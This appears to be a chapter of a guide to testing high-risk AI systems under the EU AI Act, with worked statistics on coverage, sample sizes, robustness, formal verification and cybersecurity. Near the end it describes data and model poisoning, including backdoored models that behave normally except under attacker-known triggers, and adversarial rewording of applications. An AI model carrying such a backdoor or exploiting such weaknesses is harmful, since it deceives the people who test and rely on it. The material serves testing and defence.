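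Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each factor appear at least once with every value of each other factor. Ten factors form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 45 × 16 = 720 value pairs. Each application contains 45 of these, so the theoretical minimum is 16 applications. In practice, a program that selects the combinations needs roughly 25 to 30. Covering every combination of values for three factors takes more applications, because there are 120 × 64 = 7,680 such combinations.

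*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) gives the usual justification for combinatorial coverage, which is that most software failures result from interactions between only a few parameters. This experience comes from conventional software, and it is less clear whether it holds for learned components. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that the usefulness of these metrics has depended heavily on the data set.

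The definition in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) turns this into a percentage:

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|.

Dᵗ is the set of combinations of t values that appear in the data, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. Suppose 20 of the sorter's 720 pairs are impossible, such as an age under 18 with more than ten years' experience. If the test data contain 630 of the remaining 700, pairwise coverage is 90%, and the company has 70 missing pairs to examine.

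A related measure compares two data sets by counting the combinations in one that are missing from the other. If the applications from the first three months of use contained 680 pairs and 34 were missing from the test data, 5% of the pairs seen in use would be untested.

Full pairwise coverage can still miss many faults. If the sorter fails only on scanned, two-column CVs in Turkish, the fault depends on three factors, which have 64 possible combinations. A set of 30 applications can contain at most 30 of them. More seriously, the calculation leaves out any factor that nobody has listed. If the company forgot about career breaks, its tests could cover 100% of the listed pairs without including any parent who had returned to work.

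A program can help find forgotten factors. Kim and colleagues describe input domain coverage, in which a second neural network learns the main ways inputs differ and the tester counts combinations of those features. The measure correlates strongly with fault detection, but it cannot reveal a kind of applicant who is absent from the data, so it does not replace asking people.

### What Article 10 requires of test data

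Article 10 of the Act sets quality criteria for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Under paragraph 3, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be as complete and error-free as possible, judged by what the system is meant to do. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. A system that sorts applications for German warehouse jobs therefore needs test data that resemble those applications, and a large collection of American office CVs would be a poor substitute. If a high-risk system does not involve training a model, its provider must still apply these criteria to the test data.

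The Act does not define "representative" or "complete". The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, expects test data to cover the whole operational design domain and to be sufficiently complete and representative. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), data are complete if they span the combinations of conditions, and representative if they follow the expected distribution.

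One data set can rarely do both well. Suppose 2% of suitable applicants send scanned CVs, and the sorter wrongly rejects 20% of them but only 2% of the others. A representative sample of 1,500 suitable applicants would contain about 30 scans, and the overall rejection rate would be about 2.4%. In a set with equal numbers of all four file types, a quarter would be scans and the rate would be 6.5%. With a threshold of 3%, the sorter would pass on the first set and fail on the second.

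The representative sample gives the better estimate of how many people the sorter will wrongly reject, while the balanced set shows the problem with scans more clearly. The company could use both, because Article 10(3) allows data sets to meet the criteria in combination. It could also weight the results from the balanced set by each file type's real share, which here gives 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 2.4% again.

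Some factors are hard to count because the data are sensitive. To check whether disabled applicants are represented, the company may need health information, which EU data protection law generally prohibits it from using. Article 4a, which Parliament and the Council added in 2026, permits exceptions where using such information is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The company must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. It must also restrict access to the information and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

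Article 10 also requires providers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and decide how to address them. For the 70 missing pairs, the company could collect more applications or write artificial ones, though the artificial ones may be tidier than real CVs. It could also keep such cases away from the model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) recommends designing the surrounding system so that a learned component receives only inputs within its defined domain. The rule that sends certain scans to a recruiter is a simple example.

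### Coverage targets for the three systems

The Act sets no coverage percentages, and Article 10 applies only to the sorter. The company could justify these targets by the severity of the possible failures:

| System | Ordinary code | Inputs to the learned component | Severity of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | All branches, and MC/DC for rules that decide whether a recruiter sees an application | A representative sample, all valid pairs of the ten factors, and all valid triples of job, language, file type and career break | High or very high |
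| Chatbot | All branches in the code that looks up deadlines | All valid pairs for questions about deadlines; every single value for other questions | High for deadlines, medium for other answers |
| Spam filter | All statements | Recent messages, with no target for combinations | Low |

The extra target for the sorter could in theory be met with only 64 well-chosen applications. The four factors form four groups of three, each with 64 combinations, for a total of 256. But a combination counts as covered as soon as it appears in one application. To measure how often the sorter fails on scanned CVs, for example, the company needs many applications of that kind.

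## How many test cases are enough

The number of test cases a provider needs to measure a failure rate depends on the highest rate it will accept, how confident it wants to be that the true rate is lower, and the population of inputs the claim covers. The Act leaves these choices open. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) points out that the Act does not state with what confidence a claim about a system must hold, or for how long.

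### When every test passes

Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong deadline with probability p each time somebody asks. It then answers n independent questions correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, it would answer 299 questions without a mistake slightly less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). A tester who sees 299 correct answers in a row can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

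For any other rate, the tester needs the smallest n for which

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Quality inspectors use the same arithmetic for manufactured goods, and Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* also gives 299. The rule of three approximates the 95% upper limit on the failure rate as 3/n after n passes and no failures. A limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many tests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% needs only about 50% more.

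The 95% means that a chatbot with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a chatbot that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

### When some tests fail

If the chatbot gets one of the 299 questions wrong, the tester can no longer rule out a rate of 1%. A plan that allows one failure has to include the probability of exactly one:

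(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

For p = 1%, this takes 473 tests. Allowing two failures takes 628.

The tester has to choose between these plans before testing starts. A tester who plans 299 questions but extends the test to 473 after one failure gives a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time two chances to pass. That chatbot will pass about 7.6% of such tests instead of 5%.

Strict plans also fail good systems. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 questions without a mistake only 22% of the time. The US military test centre STAT T&E COE (2013) criticises a popular rule for reliability tests on these grounds, because the rule allows a single failure and ignores the chance of rejecting an acceptable system. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a formula that limits both kinds of mistake:

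n ≥ (z₁√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z₀√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p₁)².

Here p₀ is the limit and p₁ is the rate the developer expects. The values z₁ and z₀ come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted chances of failing a good system and passing a bad one. With p₀ = 1%, p₁ = 0.5%, a 20% chance of failing a good chatbot and a 5% chance of passing a bad one, the tester needs about 1,990 questions.

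### Sample sizes for the three systems

The sample test plan for the three recruitment systems set thresholds without saying whether they applied to the failure rate in the sample or to the true rate. The difference is large for small samples. The company could apply them to the true rate and relax the confidence level as severity falls:

| Failure | Severity | Tests | Limit on the true rate | Confidence | Failures allowed |
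|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter decides differently because of a disability | Very high | 2,000 pairs | 0.5% | 95% | 4 |
| Sorter rejects a suitable applicant for another reason | High | 1,500 | 3% | 95% | 33 |
| Chatbot gives a wrong deadline | High | 500 | 0.6% | 95% | 0 |
| Chatbot denies being a machine | Medium | 300 | 1% | 95% | 0 |
| Chatbot is wrong about pay or documents | Medium | 200 | 2% | 90% | 1 |
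| Filter misplaces a message | Low | 200 | 2% | 37% | 4 |

The sorter can wrongly reject at most 33 of 1,500 suitable applicants (2.2%) if the test is to show that its true rate of wrongful rejection is below 3%. A sorter with a true rate of 2% would pass about three times in four, and one with a rate of 1.5% would almost always pass.

For the spam filter, the company checks that no more than 2% of the messages in the sample were misplaced. This is weak evidence, since a filter that misplaces 4% of messages would still pass about one time in ten, but the stakes are low. The company can choose the figures for the chatbot and the filter freely because, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes, the law directly requires accuracy only for high-risk systems.

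### What breaks the calculation

The formulas assume that the tests are independent. Suppose the 500 questions about deadlines concern only 25 vacancies, with 20 questions on each. If the chatbot misreads one vacancy, it will probably get most of those 20 questions wrong. Statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With ρ = 0.3, the 500 questions count as about 75 independent tests, and 75 passes rule out only failure rates above about 4%, rather than above 0.6%. One question about each of 500 vacancies would be much better evidence. In the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations can produce "dangerously optimistic reliability claims", according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

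The test cases must also match the mix of inputs in real use. As the example of scanned CVs showed, the same sorter can pass on a representative sample and fail on one with equal numbers of each file type. A provider can exploit this by overstating how common the easy inputs are. deVadoss simulated 500 systems, each used in eight kinds of situation, and let the simulated companies declare how often each situation occurred. To show a failure rate below 5%, a system could fail at most 11 of 400 test cases. Systems whose true failure rate was above 5% passed 0.2% of the time when companies declared the mix honestly, and 46% of the time when they overstated the easy situations. Because the systems were simulated, these percentages are weak evidence about real companies, but the same arithmetic would apply to a sorter tested mostly on neatly typed CVs.

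Repeated testing makes it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass, even if each test uses fresh data. A sorter with a true rate of exactly 3% has a 3.6% chance of passing the test with 1,500 applicants. If the company tests twenty versions of this quality, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will pass. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a company put 24 successive versions through a fresh test, and some of them failed at exactly the maximum rate. At least one unacceptable version passed in 23% of the simulated histories. Halving the permitted chance of a wrong pass before each new test cut this to 1%, but then only 21% of the good versions passed. A company that retests after every model change should decide in advance whether it would rather risk passing an unacceptable version or rejecting a good one.

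If engineers reuse a test set, studying the applicants whom the sorter wrongly rejected and adjusting the sorter until it accepts them, its score on that set will rise even if it treats new applicants no better. But a fresh set of 1,500 suitable applicants takes recruiters about 1,250 hours to assemble. A sensible compromise is to use the old set to check whether an update has broken something, and to save fresh applications for the tests that support a threshold.

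Article 9(8) requires the provider to set the threshold in advance, but this does not help much if the provider can choose the confidence level after the test. Suppose the sorter rejects 40 of the 1,500 and so fails at 95% confidence. The provider could keep the 3% limit, declare 70% confidence sufficient, and pass. The test plan should therefore fix the limit, the confidence level, the sample size and the permitted number of failures.

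Testing several metrics is a problem mainly when the provider can choose which result to report. If a system fails to meet ten independent limits, each tested at 95% confidence, it still has a 40% chance of passing at least one test, and the provider could advertise that one. A provider that wants to be 95% confident in all ten results together can divide the permitted 5% error by ten. Ruling out a rate of 1% then takes 528 test cases per metric instead of 299. If the system has to pass all ten tests, this correction is unnecessary, because a system that exceeds one limit still has to pass the test for that limit. However, a good system will fail more often. If it passes each of ten independent tests 95% of the time, it passes all ten only 60% of the time.

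Finally, a failure rate counts every failure equally. In the running example, the sorter rejects 10 of 4,000 suitable applicants a year because of a disability. A random sample of 1,500 would contain about four such cases, and the sorter could still pass, because the plan allows 33 failures of any kind. Rarer failures would probably not appear at all. deVadoss calculates that if a system fails in 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of all cases, and in 2% of the others, it passes the 400-case test 85% of the time. Testing that group separately requires 312 cases from it, and a random sample would need 31,200 cases to include that many. Looking for such cases deliberately, as the plan does with its pairs of CVs, usually takes less work.

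### The case for random samples

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that conformity assessment should have random testing at its core. They require three things:

1. a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for somebody to draw random samples from it;
2. minimum performance requirements, derived from an analysis of the risks;
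3. a test of those requirements on independent random samples.

The first is the most demanding. Nobody can write down the probability of every possible CV, so Nessler and colleagues propose describing how to obtain one case at a time. For the sorter, the description might be: "Randomly select a German warehouse employer, then one of its vacancies from the past twelve months, then one application for that vacancy." Another company could follow this instruction and obtain a comparable sample. This version gives small employers the same weight as large ones, which the provider would have to justify or correct.

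They insist on drawing the sample after training, so that no information about it can reach the model or the engineers. They therefore reject fixed test sets for certification, however carefully assembled. They accept that large samples take a lot of work, and would allow testers to draw more cases from critical regions, provided the testers adjust the calculation accordingly.

They mainly criticised the draft Act for never mentioning the random character of statistical testing, without which they considered the phrase "sufficiently representative" meaningless for a test set. The criticism still holds for the final rules on testing and data, because neither Article 9(8) nor Article 10(3) requires providers to draw test cases at random. Providers can still do so, which would make their figures easier to defend.

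Doms works for TÜV Austria, a certification company that could gain from compulsory testing, but this doesn't affect the statistical argument, which is hard to fault for ordinary use. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is weaker for deliberate attacks, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) describes a more hands-on procedure. The provider agrees on limits with the people affected by the product's quality, draws a sample from each important kind of case, and estimates a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the results. It then calculates an index of how much margin the product has within the limits. Plain bootstrapping works poorly for rare failures. If all 500 answers about deadlines are correct, every new sample also contains only correct answers, so the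 interval has zero width.

### A proposed statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes turning statistical testing into a certificate that regulators can use. A public authority first sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure. It also sets ε, which defines the range of variations, such as different phrasing or noise in a camera image, under which the system's answer must stay the same. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents. The developer then tests the system and receives a certificate only if the upper bound on the system's failure rate is no higher than δ.

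The test works as follows:

1. Draw random inputs from one category, such as images with a pedestrian, and keep those that the model classifies correctly.
2. Make many random variations of each input within ε, and record the model's confidence in its most likely wrong answer.
3. Check whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, rescale them and check again.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how likely a random variation is to make the wrong answer win.
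5. Average the results over all inputs and add a margin of error.

Steps 2 to 4 are the *RoMA* method (Levy and Katz, 2021). *gRoMA* (2023) extends it to a whole category and relies on an expert to supply representative inputs. The tester needs the model's confidence scores but not its parameters, so the method can work on a licensed model if the supplier provides those scores.

The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. In its one-sided form, a margin t with error probability α requires

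n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²).

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 14,979 inputs, about fifty times the 299 required by the zero-failure rule. It requires so many because it doesn't take into account that nearly all results are close to zero. Levy and Perl concede that using it may deny certificates to systems that are safe enough.

The best experimental support comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared RoMA with an exact method on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons each. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values, and in some cases it finished in under 16 minutes where the exact method had not finished after 24 hours. For language models that classify text as positive or negative, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution when the variations were typing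 errors. The estimates were still close in two cases that could be counted exactly, at 94.44% against a true 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%. But the formal guarantee requires a normal distribution. Without one, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε or counting every variation, which is impractical for large models.

The paper's case study is an emergency braking system for cars. The paper takes a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour from aviation and divides it among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. It doesn't report the number of images, a measured failure rate or any test results, so the case study illustrates the procedure without showing that it works. According to the paper, a developer can calculate the sample size for 10⁻⁹ in advance. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73 million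 years at a thousand images a second. An error of one percentage point, the upper end in the comparison with the exact method, is also ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

The certificate covers only the stability of correct decisions, because the first step discards every input that the model gets wrong. A sorter that consistently rejected a third of suitable applicants could therefore receive an excellent score for stability on the rest. Levy and Perl also exclude fairness, deliberate attacks and inputs outside the tested range. For the sorter, the method could show how often small changes of wording alter a correct decision, which would supplement the test with 1,500 applicants but not replace it.

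### Failure rates too low to prove by testing

Testing for failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ was a problem long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failing in ten hours must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. A tester would wait more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

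They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to find and fix faults, then extrapolate from the falling failure rate. But the last faults are so rare that, in their examples, finding just one would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had found, in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, that programs failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

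Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the tests would take about 16 days. The sorter is closer to this case than to a flight computer, since it can process a year's applications much faster than they arrive. The slow part is having people determine the right answers. To rule out that the sorter wrongly rejects one in 10,000 suitable applicants, the company would need 29,956 suitable applicants. Finding them would mean judging about 150,000 applications, which would take a total of 25,000 hours with two recruiters judging each one.

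Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar limit by a different route. They ask what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than those 1,000 hours.

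### Adding other evidence

Littlewood and Strigini agree that test results can in principle be combined with other evidence about a system, such as its design, its development process and experience with similar products, but they expect only a modest gain. For example, if a development method has succeeded in all of ten earlier projects, their formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), with n = 10, gives it a 92% chance of succeeding in the next, which is useful but far from the certainty a flight computer needs.

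*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) starts with partial knowledge from development, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value, and updates it with results from operation. The method assumes the worst about whatever the assessor does not know. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this conservative approach by calculating the worst-case probability that software will run without failure.

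A simplified example shows why the worst case matters. Suppose ordinary code copies deadlines from the vacancy database into the chatbot's answers. After a code review, an assessor is 90% confident that at most one answer in 10,000 is wrong, and assigns the remaining 10% to an undiscovered fault. If that fault would make 1% of answers wrong, 500 correct answers reduce its probability from 10% to less than 0.1%. If it would make only 0.1% of answers wrong, the same 500 tests reduce its probability only to 6.6%. A cautious assessor has to allow for the second kind of fault, and can make more progress by reviewing the code again than by asking another 500 questions.

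The calculation is only as reliable as the initial 90%, which the assessor has to justify. An assessor who works for the provider may be too generous, and two assessors may disagree. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats statistical results as one kind of argument within a safety case, a structured justification for considering a system safe. It warns that these results may be unreliable if the data is biased or conditions change.

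Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that its software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines that ruled out claiming a failure probability better than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, a limit that leads designers back to separate, redundant safety mechanisms. The 2020 framework for neural networks similarly recommends restricting use where evidence is insufficient. The sorter's provider could at first sell it only for packing jobs and have recruiters reread every rejection, then extend its use once the recruiters' corrections showed how often it was wrong.

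## Testing for robustness, attacks and unequal error rates

A system that sorts applications can wrongly reject only 2% of suitable applicants overall and still reject most of those who send a blurred scan. It may also reject suitable women twice as often as suitable men, and someone may find a way to trick it into issuing an invitation. An average error rate does not show these problems because it combines all groups and comes mostly from ordinary applications sent in good faith.

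The provider must tell deployers about these weaknesses. Under Article 13(3)(b), in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the instructions for use must state the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any known circumstances that may affect them. When appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups. This goes further than Article 15, which requires only a declaration of accuracy.

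### Damaged inputs

A corruption test starts with inputs whose correct answers the tester knows. The tester damages them in a controlled way, at several strengths, and counts how many more errors the system makes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this for photographs. They applied 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths each. For every kind of damage c, they added up a network's error rates E over the five strengths s and divided the total by that of an older network, AlexNet:

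CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The average over all 15 kinds is the mean corruption error. A newer network, ResNet-50, scored 76.7%, but it also made far fewer errors on undamaged photos (23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet). When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that the damage caused, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet, so its lower mean corruption error reflects better accuracy on all photos rather than greater robustness.

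The choice of number matters just as much for the sorter. Suppose the company takes the typed CVs of 500 suitable applicants and turns them into scans at four levels of quality. The sorter wrongly rejects 2% of the applicants on the original CVs and 3%, 5%, 9% and 19% on the scans, from best quality to worst. The plain average for the scans is 9%, and the worst result is 19%. If 70% of real scans are of the best quality, 20% of the next, 8% of the third and 2% of the worst, the expected rate is 4.2%. The provider has to choose one of these figures for its threshold, but should report the result for each quality whichever it chooses.

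Reusing the same CVs saves the recruiters from judging 2,000 more applications, but the results are not independent because they come from only 500 people. Somebody also has to look at a sample of the damaged CVs, because if a scan is too poor for a recruiter to read, "interview" is no longer the right answer and the system should pass the application to a person.

### Data from somewhere else

Artificially corrupted inputs cover only the problems a tester thinks of. Testers measure the effect of a distribution shift by using real data from a place, period or group that the training data did not include.

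In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe networks that two researchers in Romania trained to recognise German road signs and then tested on Belgian and Chinese signs.

| Network | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of 64 × 64 pixels | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| Images of 48 × 48 pixels | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |

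The first network's error rate rose from 3.55% in Germany to 11.83% in Belgium and 18.5% in China. The ranking of the networks also changed, so a company that chose between them by their German results would have picked the worse one for China.

These figures probably overstate how well the networks would perform on Belgian and Chinese roads, because the researchers removed every foreign sign without a German counterpart. That left 23 of 62 Belgian types and 15 of 58 Chinese ones. However, the three test sets contain different mixtures of signs, so some of the drop may come from the mixture rather than from unfamiliar designs.

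The sorter's provider can build a similar test from its own archive. If the archive covers 40 employers, the provider can keep all applications to five of them out of the training data. The error rate for those five is a better forecast for a new customer than the rate for a random selection of applications, because the random selection would come from employers whose habits the model has already learned. Holding back the most recent three months of applications in the same way shows how fast the sorter goes out of date.

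### When an outside test contradicts the developer

Running an AI system on a customer's data can be its hardest test. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

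In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and at the alert level they tested, the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis.

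Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. That may explain some of the missed cases, but changing the alert level would not have changed the AUC. The study covered a single hospital, so it does not establish how the model performed elsewhere. It does show why a buyer should not treat a developer's figure as a forecast for its own patients.

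### Proofs instead of samples

A corruption test tries a few versions of each input. Formal verification deals with every version within stated limits, and either proves that none of them changes the output or finds one that does. For a classifier f, an input x and a distance ε, the usual property is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

In a photo, xᵢ is the brightness of one colour in one pixel. If ε is 2/255, each value may move by up to two steps in either direction on a scale of 255. A colour photo of only 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. No tester could try every variation of it, because there can be up to 5³⁰⁷², a number with more than 2,000 digits.

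Verification programs calculate with ranges of values. Most neural networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1, and a tiny network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each part lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation shows only that the sum is at most 2. That bound is too loose to prove that the sum stays below 1.5, so the program splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second part is zero, and if x is negative, the first part is zero. The sum is therefore at most 1 in both cases, which proves that it stays below 1.5.

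Splitting also makes the method slow, because each unit that could go either way may double the number of cases. Fifty such units can produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

In the standard 24029-2, ISO/IEC (2023) turned this kind of proof into a general method with three steps:

1. Describe the system in a mathematical model that captures all its possible behaviour.
2. State the requirement mathematically, including the domain of inputs for which it must hold.
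3. Apply a formal method, which yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The standard distinguishes local from global properties. A local property concerns one example, for instance that a certain photo of a car is still classified as a car after any rotation of up to five degrees. Proving this does not show that it holds for other photos. A global property covers every possible input, and proving one is feasible mainly where each input has a clear meaning. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, an engineer can specify the possible values of inputs such as distance and speed, but nobody can do the same for the pixels of all road scenes or the wording of all CVs.

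The most common property is stability, which means that the output stays the same while the input varies. ISO/IEC note that checking stability requires knowing the expected output beforehand.

### How far the proofs reach

Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to verify. A leading verification program had 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the program proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

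| Images and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No result in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photos in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. The wide network for CIFAR-10 was more accurate than the standard one at 2/255, but the program could certify it on fewer photos and ran out of time more than twice as often. Protecting against larger changes reduced accuracy, and the network trained for 8/255 classified only 57% of ordinary photos correctly. Across all six networks, the program spent the equivalent of almost 35 days on cases it never resolved.

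Some of the competition's networks are much larger. One has 138 million parameters, although some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, are even harder to verify. The image transformers that Ladner and colleagues describe have two or three layers, and their designers kept them narrow and simplified one component. ISO/IEC identify self-attention, which relates the parts of a transformer's input to one another, as the hardest part to verify. The sorter's provider therefore can't count on a proof for its licensed language model.

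A provider can sometimes verify a small component that runs next to a language model. One benchmark uses questions in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human, as in the test plan for the applicants' chatbot. Each question was reworded in many ways, and a language model turned the versions into lists of 30 numbers. The task is to prove that a small network with 128 hidden units recognises every point in the smallest box around these lists as such a question. A chatbot could use this network as a filter and answer recognised questions with a fixed sentence. The proof covers only the box, and a new wording may lie outside it.

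Verification programs also contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The fourth-place program did so 94 times and the winner once. Rounding is one cause of disagreement, because a proof may assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds its numbers. The two can therefore differ for inputs close to a boundary. A provider that relies on a proof should repeat it with a second, independent program and test both programs on problems with known answers.

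A proof is most valuable where the network is small and a rare failure could kill someone. For most other systems, providers will rely on testing samples. A draft third part of the ISO/IEC standard covers statistical methods for the same robustness properties.

### Deliberate attacks

Random samples are a poor way to test for attacks, because an attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail. Suppose a random rewording turns a rejection by the sorter into an invitation 2% of the time. An applicant who could submit 50 independent rewordings would have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of success, without any technical skill. The company could reduce this risk by accepting only one application per person for each vacancy, and an ordinary software test would show whether that limit works.

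Article 15(5) names five weaknesses that are specific to AI. CEN/CLC's *prEN 18282*, the draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, defines them and has clauses on how to test for them. In general terms, the tests can establish the following:

| Weakness | What happens | What a test can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone manipulates the training data | Whether the provider's checks catch planted records, and how much a given number of them would change decisions |
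| Model poisoning | Someone manipulates the model or a pre-trained part of it | Whether the installed model is the one the supplier released, and whether it behaves like a trusted copy |
| Adversarial examples | A small change to an input causes a large, unwanted change in behaviour | How often a tester with stated knowledge and effort can change a decision |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone uses the system to learn about its training data, parameters or hidden instructions | How much better than guessing a tester can tell whether a particular CV was in the training data |
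| Model flaws | The design, settings or code of the model contain an exploitable weakness | Whether known weaknesses are present in this version |

A test result means little without a description of the attacker. An employee with access to the model can do more than an applicant who sees only the final decision, and a specialist can do more in a month than in a day. The draft therefore has a clause on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The employer would learn far more about the sorter from "Two specialists who saw only the decisions changed 6 of 200 rejections in five days" than from "Resistant to adversarial examples."

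Failed attacks are also limited evidence of robustness, since a better attacker might have succeeded. A proof can establish a minimum share of images that withstand every permitted change. In the first row of the verification results, the program certified 66.04% of the images and left 6.58% unresolved, so the true share is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A tester who relied only on attacks might miss some of the vulnerable images and report a higher figure.

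Poisoning is hard to detect through testing because a manipulated model may behave normally except in rare circumstances that only the attacker knows. It can therefore pass thousands of ordinary test cases. Checking records of where the data and the model came from is likely to reveal more than testing the system on another thousand CVs.

CEN/CLC concede in the draft that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. They group the measures against each attack under the Act's five verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. A provider should test detection and response as well as prevention. For example, a tester could plant 20 altered records, then measure how many the provider notices within a day and how long it takes to restore a clean model.

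### When other cybersecurity evidence counts

A high-risk system can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by way of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. Article 42(3), which the European Parliament and Council added to the AI Act in 2026, makes this depend on three conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act:

- the product meets that law's essential cybersecurity requirements;
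- the manufacturer's processes, for example for handling vulnerabilities, meet them too;
- the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

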